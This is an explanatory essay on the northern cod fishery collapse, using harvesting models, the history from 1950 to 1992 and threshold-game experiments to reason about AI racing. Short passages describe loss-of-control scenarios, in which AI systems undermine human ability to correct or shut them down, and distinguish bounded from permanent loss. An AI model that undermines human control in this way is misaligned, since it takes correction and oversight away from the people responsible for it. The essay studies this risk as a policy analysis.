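# Fishery Collapses at Unknown Stock Thresholds and What They Show About AI Racing

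## Fish stocks, collapse points and the comparison with AI

A fishery collapses when boats take fish faster than the population replaces them, for long enough that little remains to catch. The best-known case is northern cod, the Atlantic cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Canada closed that fishery in 1992, after foreign fleets and then its own had depleted the population. Each fleet gained by taking more fish, though all of them shared the resulting loss. Nobody had worked out beforehand how small the population could get before continued fishing would make it collapse.

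Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see the same pattern among the companies and states competing to build more capable systems, where whoever pushes further gains, but all of them face disaster at a point that none can see. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, treats overfishing and an AI arms race as examples of a collective action problem, in which the parties' individually sensible choices add up to an outcome that nobody wants. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a small model to show a related idea. Several agents push on a system, and no single push carries it past the line where more pushing does harm, but together the pushes do, and at least one agent has failed to allow for the others. Manheim calls this "accidental steering", and it can happen without malice.

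The comparison has four possible readings. One is that rivals who cannot see a threshold will cross it, because each keeps the gain from its own next step and bears only part of the loss. Another is that an unseen threshold can restrain rivals, because any further step might be the ruinous one. A third is that the danger to the cod was visible all along, and the people in charge discounted it. The fourth is that AI differs too much from fishing for the comparison to hold.

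### An AI race and loss of control

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states speed up AI development for fear that a rival will beat them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the harm in its definition, in which competitors develop and deploy AI quickly for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

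Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, separate three dangers in a race between the United States and China. A state that races may lose to its rival, or it may set off a war, and both of those are familiar from older arms races. It may also lose control of what it builds. Only this last danger resembles a collapsed fishery, because it falls on the winner too. (How much of a race exists is itself in dispute. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.)

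Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems they have built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, and people would have to deploy them somewhere that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree about what level or combination of capabilities would be enough, so the threshold, if there is one, has no agreed location. It probably also shifts with how much access people grant the systems.

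Researchers also disagree about whether losing control of AI is a serious prospect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak, but still recommends that regulators monitor the abilities that could make them possible. This uncertainty is deeper than the one about cod, because people in Newfoundland knew that it was possible to catch too many fish.

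Definitions of loss of control also disagree on whether the loss is permanent. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions and finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for people to regain control, while several others suggest that there is no clear way to do so. The paper proposes a scale that includes "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can contain with some sacrifice, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. Fisheries science has a similar distinction, which follows from the mathematics of how fish populations grow.

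### How a stock grows and how fishing shrinks it

A stock is a population of one fish species in one area that scientists assess and managers regulate as a unit. A very small stock adds little weight in a year because it has few breeders, and a very large one adds little because the fish compete for food. A stock of intermediate size adds the most, and a fishery can take that surplus every year without shrinking the stock.

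Scientists usually track a stock's spawning stock biomass, the total weight of the fish old enough to breed. Managers usually control fishing through a total allowable catch (TAC), the legal limit on the weight of fish taken from the stock in a year. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern Cod NAFO Divisions 2J3KL 2024 Stock Assessment* (2024) estimates that the spawning stock biomass of northern cod has been roughly 300,000 to 400,000 tonnes since 2016, with fishing removing about 13,000 to 16,000 tonnes a year.

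Fishing mortality, written F, is the rate at which fishing kills fish. The rate applies continuously to a stock that shrinks during the year, so F is not the percentage of the stock caught in a year. If nothing else killed fish, fishing would remove a share 1 − e^(−F) of the stock in a year. An F of 0.45 would therefore remove about 36 per cent, and an F of 0.20 about 18 per cent.

Managers can easily exceed their target fishing rate if they overestimate the stock. Suppose they want a fishing mortality rate (F) of 0.20 and set the total allowable catch (TAC) at 18 per cent of their stock estimate. If the true stock is half the estimate, boats that land exactly the legal limit will take 36 per cent of it.

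### Where the collapse point lies

The standard model of a fished stock, which Li, Liu and Tu (2026), review in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, starts from an equation for growth. With a fixed catch subtracted, it reads:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − H

B is the weight of the stock, and dB/dt is how fast that weight changes. K is the largest stock the environment can support, r is the growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful, and H is the catch. Growth peaks when the stock is half of K.

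The table uses an invented stock with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000. It shows the stock's yearly growth at several sizes and what happens when boats catch a fixed 84 or 64 a year. Stock sizes and catches are in thousands of tonnes.

| Stock size | Growth per year | Change with a catch of 84 | Change with a catch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | −48 | −28 |
| 200 | 64 | −20 | 0 |
| 250 | 75 | −9 | +11 |
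| 300 | 84 | 0 | +20 |
| 500 | 100 | +16 | +36 |
| 700 | 84 | 0 | +20 |
| 800 | 64 | −20 | 0 |

With a catch of 84, growth equals the catch when the stock is 700 and again when it is 300. If a bad year cuts the stock from 700 to 500, growth exceeds the catch and the stock climbs back. If the stock slips from 300 to 250, growth falls short of the catch, so the stock shrinks, growth falls further, and the stock runs down to zero. So 300 is the collapse point, the stock size below which that catch drives the stock down. *Stability analysis and optimal control of the logistic equation* (Lemos-Silva, Vaz and Torres, 2024) proves the general result. For catch H, carrying capacity K and growth rate r, the balance points lie at ½(K ± √(K² − 4HK/r)), and a stock recovers only from above the lower one.

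The fall begins very slowly. At 290, just under the collapse point, the stock loses less than 2 in the first year, well under 1 per cent of its weight. Solving the equation from there, the stock needs about nine and a half years to drop from 290 to 250, and then only about eight and a half to lose everything that is left. Any realistic survey error would swamp the early decline. (No real fleet could go on taking 84 from the last remnants, so the very end of the story is artificial.)

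Cutting the catch to 64 moves the balance points to 800 and 200, so a stock of 250, which would have collapsed under the larger catch, now grows. If the catch exceeds 100, there is no balance point and the stock falls from any starting size. The collapse point therefore depends on the catch as well as on biology. This is important for the comparison with AI because the total catch is the sum of what all the rivals take. Even a fleet that knew r and K exactly could not locate the collapse point without also knowing what the other fleets were going to do.

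In this model, the collapse point depends on the catch being a fixed weight. If boats instead take a fixed share of the stock, the catch shrinks as the stock does. Lemos-Silva and colleagues show that the stock then settles at K(1 − F/r) from any starting size, as long as F is below r. For the invented stock, an F of 0.20 leads to a steady 500, with no collapse point. An F of 0.45 is above r, so the stock falls to zero. Real management falls between the two cases. Officials revise a TAC every so often, but it is a fixed weight between revisions, and it stays close to a fixed weight across revisions if their estimate of the stock does not follow the real decline.

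### When stopping is not enough

In this model, closing the fishery always lets the stock recover, because any stock above zero grows when H is zero. The invented stock, reduced to 50, would return to 500 after a little more than seven years without fishing.

Some populations may not behave so kindly when they are small. Depensation, which biologists also call the Allee effect, is a fall in a population's growth rate per head when it becomes small. Scattered fish may have trouble finding mates, or the same number of predators may eat a larger share of fewer young. Mild depensation only slows recovery. The severe form reverses growth, and one equation for it is:

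dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K)(B/A − 1)

The last factor turns negative when the stock is below A. If A is 100 and the other numbers stay the same, a stock of 80 shrinks by about 6 a year even with no fishing. A fishing ban would let the stock recover if it began at 110 but not at 90, and a survey could hardly tell those two sizes apart. The last factor also inflates growth in large stocks, so the equation is useful for what happens near A but should not replace the table above.

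*Collapse and recovery times in non-linear harvesting with demographic stochasticity* (2019) describes A as a critical abundance below which extinction is certain. It traces interest in models with such a threshold to stocks, including northern cod, that failed to recover after governments cut fishing. However, Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, found no evidence of depensation in northern cod.

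People can reverse a collapse of the first kind by stopping fishing, provided somebody makes them stop. With severe depensation, once the stock has fallen below A, stopping is too late, and only an outside change, such as more food or fewer predators, could reverse the decline. The two cases call for very different amounts of caution. If stopping always works, rivals can learn from a mistake and recover after some lean years, but otherwise they have to hold back before they have any proof of where A lies. Arguments about AI that refer only to "a threshold" tend to omit this distinction, which is much like the one Stix and colleagues draw between bounded and strict loss of control.

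### The line that managers draw

Managers cannot reasonably find a collapse point by crossing it, so they set a limit reference point, the stock size below which they consider serious harm to be occurring. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A Harvest Strategy Compliant with the Precautionary Approach* (2006) places it where the stock's productivity is already impaired, but above the level where extinction becomes a concern. A stock below the limit is in the "critical" zone. The next zone up is "cautious", where managers must cut the catch step by step as the stock declines, and the zone above that is "healthy".

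The limit is an estimate that depends a good deal on convention. Marentette, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Thresholds to Serious Harm*, reviewed Canadian practice for the fisheries department and concluded that no single choice of limit is correct. The risk to a stock generally rises gradually, and scientists may be unable to determine it precisely until they observe serious harm, which may by then be irreversible. Under the guidance, they should therefore set the limit above any Allee threshold, not at it. Direct evidence of serious harm is rare, so they often use a default of 40 per cent of the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch.

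Fisheries and Oceans Canada uses a different rule for northern cod. It sets the limit at the spawning stock biomass that yields half the maximum predicted recruitment, which is the number of young fish that join the stock. Regular calls both this 50 per cent and the default rule's 40 per cent subjective. He prefers the recruitment rule partly because its estimates vary less. Across models with different assumptions about natural deaths, they differed by 48,000 tonnes, compared with about 260,000 tonnes for the default. A stock's position relative to its limit is also uncertain. In 2024 the department estimated that northern cod was about 20 per cent above its limit, with a 22 per cent chance that it was below.

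The invented stock's collapse point can be well above the managers' limit. Its largest sustainable catch comes at a size of 500, so the default rule sets the limit at 200. With a catch of 64, the collapse point is also 200, but with a catch of 84 it is 300. At the higher catch, a stock of 250 would be above the limit but still decline to zero, unless managers cut the catch as the cautious zone requires.

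## Northern cod from open access to closure, 1950 to 1992

Northern cod had no legal catch limit until 1973, and for most of its history it did not appear to need one. Boats took an average of about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950, according to *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), the report of a panel that reviewed the science for Canada's fisheries minister. This figure is rough because the panel relied heavily on old records of dried fish, so it had to assume how much fresh cod went into each tonne of dried. It also assumed that 74 per cent of Newfoundland's cod came from this stock. Even on the panel's more generous assumptions, the catch stayed below 350,000 tonnes in every year before 1959.

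Most Newfoundland crews depended on the cod moving into shallow water to feed in summer. They set traps and lines there, in the same spots year after year. In winter the cod gathered to spawn near the outer edge of the continental shelf, in water too deep for the gear of the time. Some places had poor catches for several years running, but the stock as a whole showed no obvious decline.

### Factory trawlers and the peak of 1968

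In the 1950s large trawlers began towing nets through the deep water where the cod spawned. Factory freezer trawlers followed. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, these ships could stay at sea for months while their crews processed and froze hundreds of tons of fish on board. Sonar and other electronic aids helped them find concentrations of cod even as the stock shrank. Any country could send ships because Canada's waters extended only three nautical miles from the coast, and twelve from 1970.

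West Germany led, and other European countries soon followed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) reports that the catch peaked in 1968 at 810,000 tonnes, which is more than three times the old average. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador puts the foreign share that year at about 80 per cent.

*Historical Catches of Selected Species by Stock Area and Country* (1980), from the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), breaks down catches by country from 1969. NAFO is an intergovernmental body that began work in 1979. The table gives catches of northern cod in thousands of tonnes.

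| Country | 1969 | 1974 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 148 | 96 | 7 |
| Portugal | 146 | 84 | 8 |
| Canada | 116 | 36 | 102 |
| Spain | 102 | 56 | 9 |
| West Germany | 61 | 36 | 3 |
| Poland | 60 | 32 | 3 |
| France | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| East Germany | 31 | 25 | 2 |
| Others | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| All countries | 748 | 373 | 139 |

No country took as much as a fifth of the 1969 catch. If the Soviet fleet, the largest, had not fished and the others had fished as they did, the catch would still have been about 600,000 tonnes.

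The total catch halved in five years and then fell by more than half again. Inshore crews had not caused the surge, but their catch also fell, to 35,000 tonnes in 1974. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador reports that the weight of fish available to catch fell by 82 per cent between 1962 and 1977.

### What the international commission could and could not do

Before the trawlers arrived, governments had set up the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries (ICNAF) under a 1949 treaty to conserve these fish. It eventually had 18 members. *Overfishing Outside the 200-Mile Limit* (Emery 1996), a briefing for Canada's Parliament, describes its powers. Each member had one vote, and a two-thirds majority could adopt a rule. In the early 1960s the rules mostly set minimum mesh sizes for nets, so that small fish could escape. ICNAF first set total allowable catches (TACs) in 1970,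 for certain stocks, and a 1971 amendment let it divide a TAC into national quotas. By 1974 it was also closing some areas and seasons to fishing and restricting the size of vessels.

The International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries could not force countries to obey its rules. Under a 1964 protocol, a country that formally objected to a rule could ignore it. The rules also rested on poor information. Countries reported their catches incompletely, especially the fish that crews caught by accident or threw back, and each year's scientific advice described the stock as it had been two years earlier. When a stock was shrinking quickly, that delay alone made the advice too optimistic.

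Northern cod got its first total allowable catch (TAC) in 1973, five years after catches peaked. At first, the TAC was higher than what the boats could catch. It was 657,000 tonnes for 1974, when all the fleets together landed about 373,000, and 300,000 tonnes for 1976, when they landed 214,000. Emery (1992), in *The Northern Cod Crisis*, finds that the TACs of 1973 to 1976 did not restrict any fleet.

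ICNAF became stricter shortly before it was dissolved. By the mid-1970s its members expected coastal states to take control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles. Canada would then decide who could fish off its coast, and the members wanted to stay on good terms with it, so they agreed to its proposals to limit the number of fishing days and to set quotas by a more cautious formula.

### The 200-mile limit and the F0.1 rule

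Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) on 1 January 1977, without waiting for the United Nations talks on the law of the sea to finish. Foreign boats could still fish inside the limit, but only for what Canada allowed. Canadian boats soon replaced most of them, and Canada's share of the northern cod catch rose from about 10 per cent in 1974 to 74 per cent in 1978.

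The cautious formula became Canadian policy under the name F0.1, a level of fishing mortality based on how much catch a given number of young fish can yield. Heavier fishing increases that catch, but each increase in effort adds less than the last because boats increasingly take fish that would have grown larger. At a level called Fmax, more fishing adds nothing. F0.1 is the lower level at which a little more fishing adds a tenth as much to the catch as it would if the stock were almost unfished.

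For northern cod, Harris equates F0.1 with catching about 20 per cent of the exploitable stock each year, while Emery puts it at about 16 per cent. Officials set the total allowable catch by applying the target share to stock estimates that were too high. Harris's panel concluded that fishing mortality after 1977 had been at least double the target.

The stock grew anyway, at least until 1984. The panel attributed this mostly to good numbers of young fish from earlier years. Officials raised the TAC from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. A federal task force predicted in 1982 that Canada's quota alone would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987, but the entire TAC never rose above 266,000.

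### Canada's own expansion

Canadian companies borrowed heavily after 1977 to buy boats and build processing plants. By 1981 many were in financial trouble, as American demand weakened and interest rates rose. The government appointed the 1982 task force under pressure from the banks and the industry. Harris points out that the federal government controlled the catch while the province licensed the plants, so one government could approve a plant whose fish supply depended on the other. The expansion also gave more people a reason to want high quotas. By the end of the decade, communities along this coast had about 16,300 full-time and part-time fishermen and 18,600 plant workers.

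Inshore crews also invested, buying larger boats and more gillnets. Many worked farther from the coast, so the "inshore" catch in the table below increasingly includes fish from deeper water. The figures, from Emery, are in thousands of tonnes, and the offshore column includes catches by foreign boats.

| Year | TAC | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 81 | 57 | 138 |
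| 1980 | 180 | 97 | 79 | 176 |
| 1982 | 230 | 113 | 117 | 230 |
| 1984 | 266 | 98 | 135 | 232 |
| 1986 | 266 | 72 | 179 | 251 |
| 1988 | 266 | 101 | 168 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 103 | 151 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 113 | 106 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

Between 1982 and 1986, the inshore catch fell by more than a third while the offshore catch rose by half. The total rose by less than a tenth, so it did not show this shift. The table's 1991 figures are probably too low. It gives an offshore catch of 90,000 tonnes for that year, but NAFO (1992) records a Canadian surveillance estimate of 111,000 tonnes.

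### The Nose and Tail of the Grand Banks

Canada's limit did not cover the whole continental shelf. The "Nose" and "Tail" of the Grand Banks, in the northeast and southeast, extend beyond it, and the Flemish Cap, a separate bank farther east, lies outside it. Northern cod crossed the limit onto the Nose during their seasonal migrations, but on average over the year only about 3 to 5 per cent of them were outside it. The cod on the Tail belong mainly to a neighbouring stock.

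NAFO replaced ICNAF as the regulator of fishing beyond the limit, but its founding treaty kept the old weakness of letting members opt out. A quota adopted by NAFO's fisheries commission bound every member except those that objected within 60 days, and members could object to any kind of measure as often as they liked. Canada managed the entire northern cod stock because nearly all of it lived inside the limit. In September 1985, NAFO adopted a ban on fishing for northern cod on the Nose, starting in 1986.

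Spain and Portugal joined the European Community that same year. According to Emery, this doubled the number of fishermen in the Community and increased its fishing capacity by 75 per cent. Much of that capacity ended up off Newfoundland because other countries had also adopted 200-mile limits and turned Spanish fleets away, and the Community offered those fleets little fishing in its own waters, according to Franckx, Van den Bossche and VanderZwaag in *Canada, the European Union and Regional Fisheries Management in the North Atlantic*.

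The Community argued that it had a right to fish in international waters, that a ban on the Nose made no sense while Canada was fishing the same stock in its own waters, and that European boats had worked there for hundreds of years. It also wanted NAFO to set quotas at Fmax instead of F0.1, arguing that the existing measures were needlessly strict and ignored the hardship of its fishing communities, but no other NAFO member supported this.

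So the Community opted out and set its own limits. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2334/86* (Council of the European Communities, 1986) allowed its vessels 68,560 tonnes of northern cod for 1986, minus anything they caught inside national waters, although NAFO's ban allowed them none on the Nose. The Community's limit was about a quarter of the TAC Canada had set for the entire stock. The same regulation allowed another 26,400 tonnes of the neighbouring cod stock.

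Franckx and colleagues cite some 48 Community objections between 1985 and 1991. They took the number from Canada's written argument in a later court case against Spain, so it comes from one side of the dispute. It covers all the stocks that NAFO regulated, not only cod.

It is harder to establish how much northern cod foreign boats caught outside the limit. For 1985 to 1987, Harris gives the total foreign catch from the stock, inside and outside the limit, and the amount Canada allowed foreign boats to take. If those boats kept to their allowance inside the limit, the rest of their catch came from outside. The table subtracts the allowance from the total catch, in tonnes, and ignores cod that crews caught by accident while fishing for other species.

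| Year | Reported foreign catch | Canada's allowance | Rough catch outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 44,199 | 16,200 | 28,000 |
| 1986 | 66,583 | 9,500 | 57,000 |
| 1987 | 35,653 | 9,500 | 26,000 |

The estimate for 1986 is more than a fifth of the total catch from the stock that year. For 1988, Emery gives a total of 269,000 tonnes and a Canadian catch of 242,000, which leaves about 27,000 for foreign boats on both sides of the line. The total for 1989 exceeded the TAC by about 18,000 tonnes, which Emery attributes to foreign fishing on the Nose.

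Canadian officials, using logbooks and sightings from patrols, estimated that foreign boats took 48,900 tonnes outside the limit in 1991. They attributed 41,900 tonnes to Community vessels and the rest to vessels from countries outside NAFO. Portugal, Spain and Germany reported about 24,500 tonnes between them for that year. Both sides had a stake in the figure, and the true catch may lie between the two. By early 1992 the fish were scarce on the Nose as well. Community boats caught about 6,900 tonnes there from January to April, compared with 21,600 in the same months of 1991, though a similar number of vessels was fishing.

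### The closure of July 1992

New calculations showed that the stock was smaller than officials had thought, and Canada began lowering the TAC in 1989, but scientists had called for much deeper cuts. Catches exceeded the TAC in 1989 and 1990. In 1991, as in 1974, the catch was below the TAC. The 1991 shortfall was large, and inshore crews caught only about half of their allowance.

On 24 February 1992 the fisheries minister cut that year's total allowable catch by 35 per cent, to 120,000 tonnes. The cut effectively ended the winter trawler fishery and affected as many as 8,000 jobs. At the end of March, seven Canadian trawlers sailed beyond Canada's 200-mile limit to take "symbolic custody" of the fishery there, in protest at European fishing. The European Community suspended its own cod fishing outside the limit on 3 June.

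Emery reports that the spawning stock biomass had by then fallen to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, from about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million thirty years earlier. NAFO's scientists met in June, at Canada's request, to check the Canadian data. They confirmed that the stock had declined rapidly and was at or near its lowest observed level, but they could not say why. They noted unusually cold water and a growing seal population. They thought seals could have contributed to the decline but could not account for it.

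The minister closed the fishery on 2 July 1992. He announced a two-year moratorium, with emergency payments of $225 to $406 a week for about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers who had used up their unemployment insurance or did not qualify for it. The government offered older workers early retirement, offered to retire the licences of fishermen who wanted to leave, and paid for retraining. It also helped owners maintain their idle boats, which would be useful if fishing resumed in 1994 as planned.

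According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador, about 30,000 people in the province lost their jobs. That is close to Emery's estimate that the fishery directly and indirectly supported 31,000 jobs in 1991, nine in ten of them in the province. NAFO (1994) put the total catch for 1992 at about 29,000 tonnes, less than 4 per cent of the 1968 peak.

Canada and the European Community agreed quickly once there were few cod left to catch. In September 1992 NAFO voted unanimously to ban fishing for northern cod outside the limit in 1993, and the Community accepted the ban. In December Canada and the Community agreed to propose a permanent split of any future TAC, with 95 per cent for Canada and 5 per cent for the Community. The moratorium, originally planned for two years, lasted until 2024, although small inshore fisheries operated in most of those years.

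### The Turbot War

Spanish and Portuguese crews had meanwhile turned to Greenland halibut, which Canadians call turbot, and the same governments were soon in dispute over it. Spain's catch rose from 13 tonnes in 1989 to more than 40,000 in 1994, according to Canadian figures that Franckx and colleagues cite. NAFO set its first TAC for the stock, 27,000 tonnes for 1995, and gave the European Union, as the Community had become, 3,400 tonnes. The Union objected and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes. On 9 March 1995 Canadian officers fired machine-gun bursts across the bow of a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters, then boarded it and arrested its captain. Spain reportedly sent a navy ship. In April the two sides settled on 10,000 tonnes each for that year, and Canada dropped the regulation under which it had seized the ship. They also agreed to put independent observers on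 all their vessels in the area, and NAFO extended this requirement to every member's boats on the Nose and Tail from January 1996.

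## The case that rivals who cannot see a threshold will cross it

The most pessimistic reading of the cod collapse is an argument in two steps. First, rival fleets deplete a stock even when they know everything about it, because each bears only part of the loss it causes. Second, knowing the collapse point could still stop them before they reach it, since no fleet gains by destroying the fishery, but nobody knows where that point is. Economists developed the first step to explain fishing. Most work on the second concerns climate change, though it has also been applied to fisheries.

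### How rivals deplete a stock that they understand perfectly

The economist Howard Scott Gordon set out the basic problem in 1954. When nobody owns a fishery, boats keep joining it until they can no longer make a profit, and every newcomer leaves fewer fish for the rest. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised the idea as the "tragedy of the commons". Da Costa (2025) recounts in *Fishing is not an easy game* how Elinor Ostrom challenged it in 1990 by showing that some communities manage shared resources without private ownership or state control. Da Costa doubts that industrial fishing can meet her conditions, which include a clearly defined membership and quick, cheap ways to resolve conflicts.

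Gordon's boats respond to current profits. A country might look further ahead and leave fish in the sea to breed, and Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, worked out what happens when two countries both do so. Their model of the stock is:

x(next year) = (x − c₁ − c₂)^α

Here x is the stock, c₁ and c₂ are the two countries' catches, α is a number between 0 and 1, and β is the weight a country gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. Next year's stock is what remains after the harvest, raised to the power α, and an unfished stock settles at 1. Each country knows the size of the stock, the growth rule and how the other will behave, so the model contains no uncertainty.

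A single owner leaves a share αβ of the stock in the sea each year. Two rivals between them leave αβ/(2 − αβ), which is always less. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) solves the model for any number of countries, and one line of the solution explains the difference:

share left in the sea = αβ × (1 − share that a country's rivals will take next year)

Suppose that α is 0.5 and β is 0.95. A single owner has no rivals and leaves 47.5 per cent of the stock. If there are two countries, each expects the other to take about 34 per cent of whatever is there next year, so it can count on only 66 per cent of any fish that it spares. Together they leave about 31 per cent. The table shows the results for larger numbers of countries. (The long-run stock equals the share left only because α is 0.5.)

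| Countries | Share of stock left each year | Long-run stock | Total yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 0.475 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 0.311 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 15.3% | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.083 | 0.076 |

Two rivals end up with a stock about a third smaller than a single owner would keep, and they catch about 14 per cent less fish every year. Neither can prevent this alone, even though both can foresee it.

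Some changes to the model make overfishing worse. If one country sets its catch first and the other has to adjust, the long-run stock in this example falls to about 0.226. *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand* (Masoudi and Santugini, 2014) lets each country's demand for fish grow over time. A country that expects its rival's demand to grow takes more now, while joint managers who expect the same growth take less to build up the stock.

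In the main version of the model, the stock is depleted but never collapses, because it grows proportionally faster as it shrinks. Levhari and Mirman also considered a stock that multiplies by a constant factor each year, which rivalry can drive towards extinction. With β at 0.95, the conditions that Da Costa reproduces imply that joint managers would let the stock grow if its natural growth exceeded about 5.3 per cent a year. Two rivals would drive it towards extinction unless that rate exceeded about 10.5 per cent. A stock with natural growth of 8 per cent a year would therefore grow under joint management but decline towards extinction under two rivals.

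In Levhari and Mirman's model, countries cannot threaten each other. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) lets each country's catch depend on the others' past behavior, and gives conditions under which rivals can then reach an efficient outcome. So rivalry does not have to end in depletion. But a threat of retaliation works only if countries can see what the others catch, and the members of the commission that regulated northern cod before 1977 reported their catches incompletely.

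### What a visible threshold would change

Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that a catastrophic threshold in a known place can turn a prisoner's dilemma between countries into a coordination problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by refusing to hold back whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back. In the coordination problem, each wants to hold back as long as the others do. Nobody then has to police the agreement, because a country that breaks it brings the disaster on itself. If the threshold's location is uncertain, the prisoner's dilemma usually returns.

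*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) turns this argument into a game for ten players. Each player starts with €11 and can buy up to 20 chips, which stand for restraint. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought pays every player €0.05. If the group buys fewer chips than the threshold, each player loses €15.

When the players know that the threshold is 150, an equal share is 15 chips each. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group is certain to be safe only if it contributes 200 chips, so an equal share is all 20 of each player's chips. The table gives one player's expected payoff, calculated from these rules and excluding a separate €20 that each player received to cover losses.

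| Threshold | What the other nine do | Payoff from buying an equal share | Payoff from buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Buy 15 chips each | €12.50 | €2.75 |
| 150 | Buy nothing | −€9.25 | −€4.00 |
| 100 to 200 | Buy 20 chips each | €10.00 | €17.00 |
| 100 to 200 | Buy nothing | −€14.00 | −€4.00 |

With a known threshold, refusing to contribute costs a player €9.75 if the others all do their part. An outcome in which nobody contributes is also stable, but players who can talk to each other have strong reason to agree to contribute. With the uncertain threshold, a player does better by refusing, whatever the others do. A player who buys nothing while the others buy 20 each saves €11, gives up €1 in returns, and raises the chance of disaster from zero to 20 per cent, an expected cost of €3. The same refusal costs the other nine players €36 in total.

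Uncertainty about the threshold can make a chip worth less to its buyer than it costs. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips, the last chip needed costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1, although the chip is worth €2 to the whole group.

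Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derive the width at which the game changes from one kind of problem to the other:

widest range = loss ÷ (cost of a chip − its return to the buyer) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

In a narrower range, players only have to coordinate. In a wider one, they are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

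Barrett gives an example with 20 countries whose costs rise as they do more. If the threshold is exactly 600 units of effort, the countries are jointly better off preventing the disaster when each would otherwise lose at least 50, and each will do its part without enforcement when the loss is at least 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 500 to 700, the loss that makes prevention jointly worthwhile rises only to 113. The loss needed for each country to do its part without enforcement rises to 11,560 in Barrett's table, although his payoff formula appears to give about 6,800. With either figure, the countries would fail to prevent a very large class of disasters that they would all want to prevent.

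Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine would solve the problem, if it were certain to set off a catastrophe once pollution reached a chosen level. An artificial threshold could serve the same purpose as a natural one, as long as the consequences of crossing it were certain. A limit reference point could in principle play this role for a fish stock, but the two commissions that regulated fishing off Newfoundland let any member opt out of a rule by objecting to it. Barrett's more practical model is the Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty that restricts trade with countries that don't join.

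### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg ran the chip game in 2012 with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Before buying chips, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. Half the groups knew that the threshold was 150. The other half knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number at the end. In each half, some groups faced a loss of exactly €15 and others a random loss of €10 to €20.

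Of the 20 groups with a known threshold, 18 averted the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. None of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold averted the loss. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had at most a one-in-five chance. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

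The groups with an unknown threshold proposed higher targets than the others, averaging about 166 chips against about 150, but they bought only about 80. Misjudgement of the odds does not seem to explain this, since the players' guesses about the threshold averaged close to the middle of the range. The players were not purely selfish either, since their most common choice was to buy the ten cheap chips and stop, while theory predicts that nobody will buy any.

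The 2014 paper reports on narrower ranges, with ten groups of ten students for each range. The groups in the table's first and last rows appear to be the same as in 2012, so the new evidence comes from the 30 groups in between.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avert the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
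| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of averting the loss. Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts, which is unusually good agreement between a prediction and an experiment. The result suggests that people would need to know a threshold very precisely before the knowledge helped them. The exact width depends on this game's payoffs and does not carry over to real fisheries, but fisheries science is far from such precision. In 2024 Canada's scientists could not be sure which side of its limit reference point northern cod was on.

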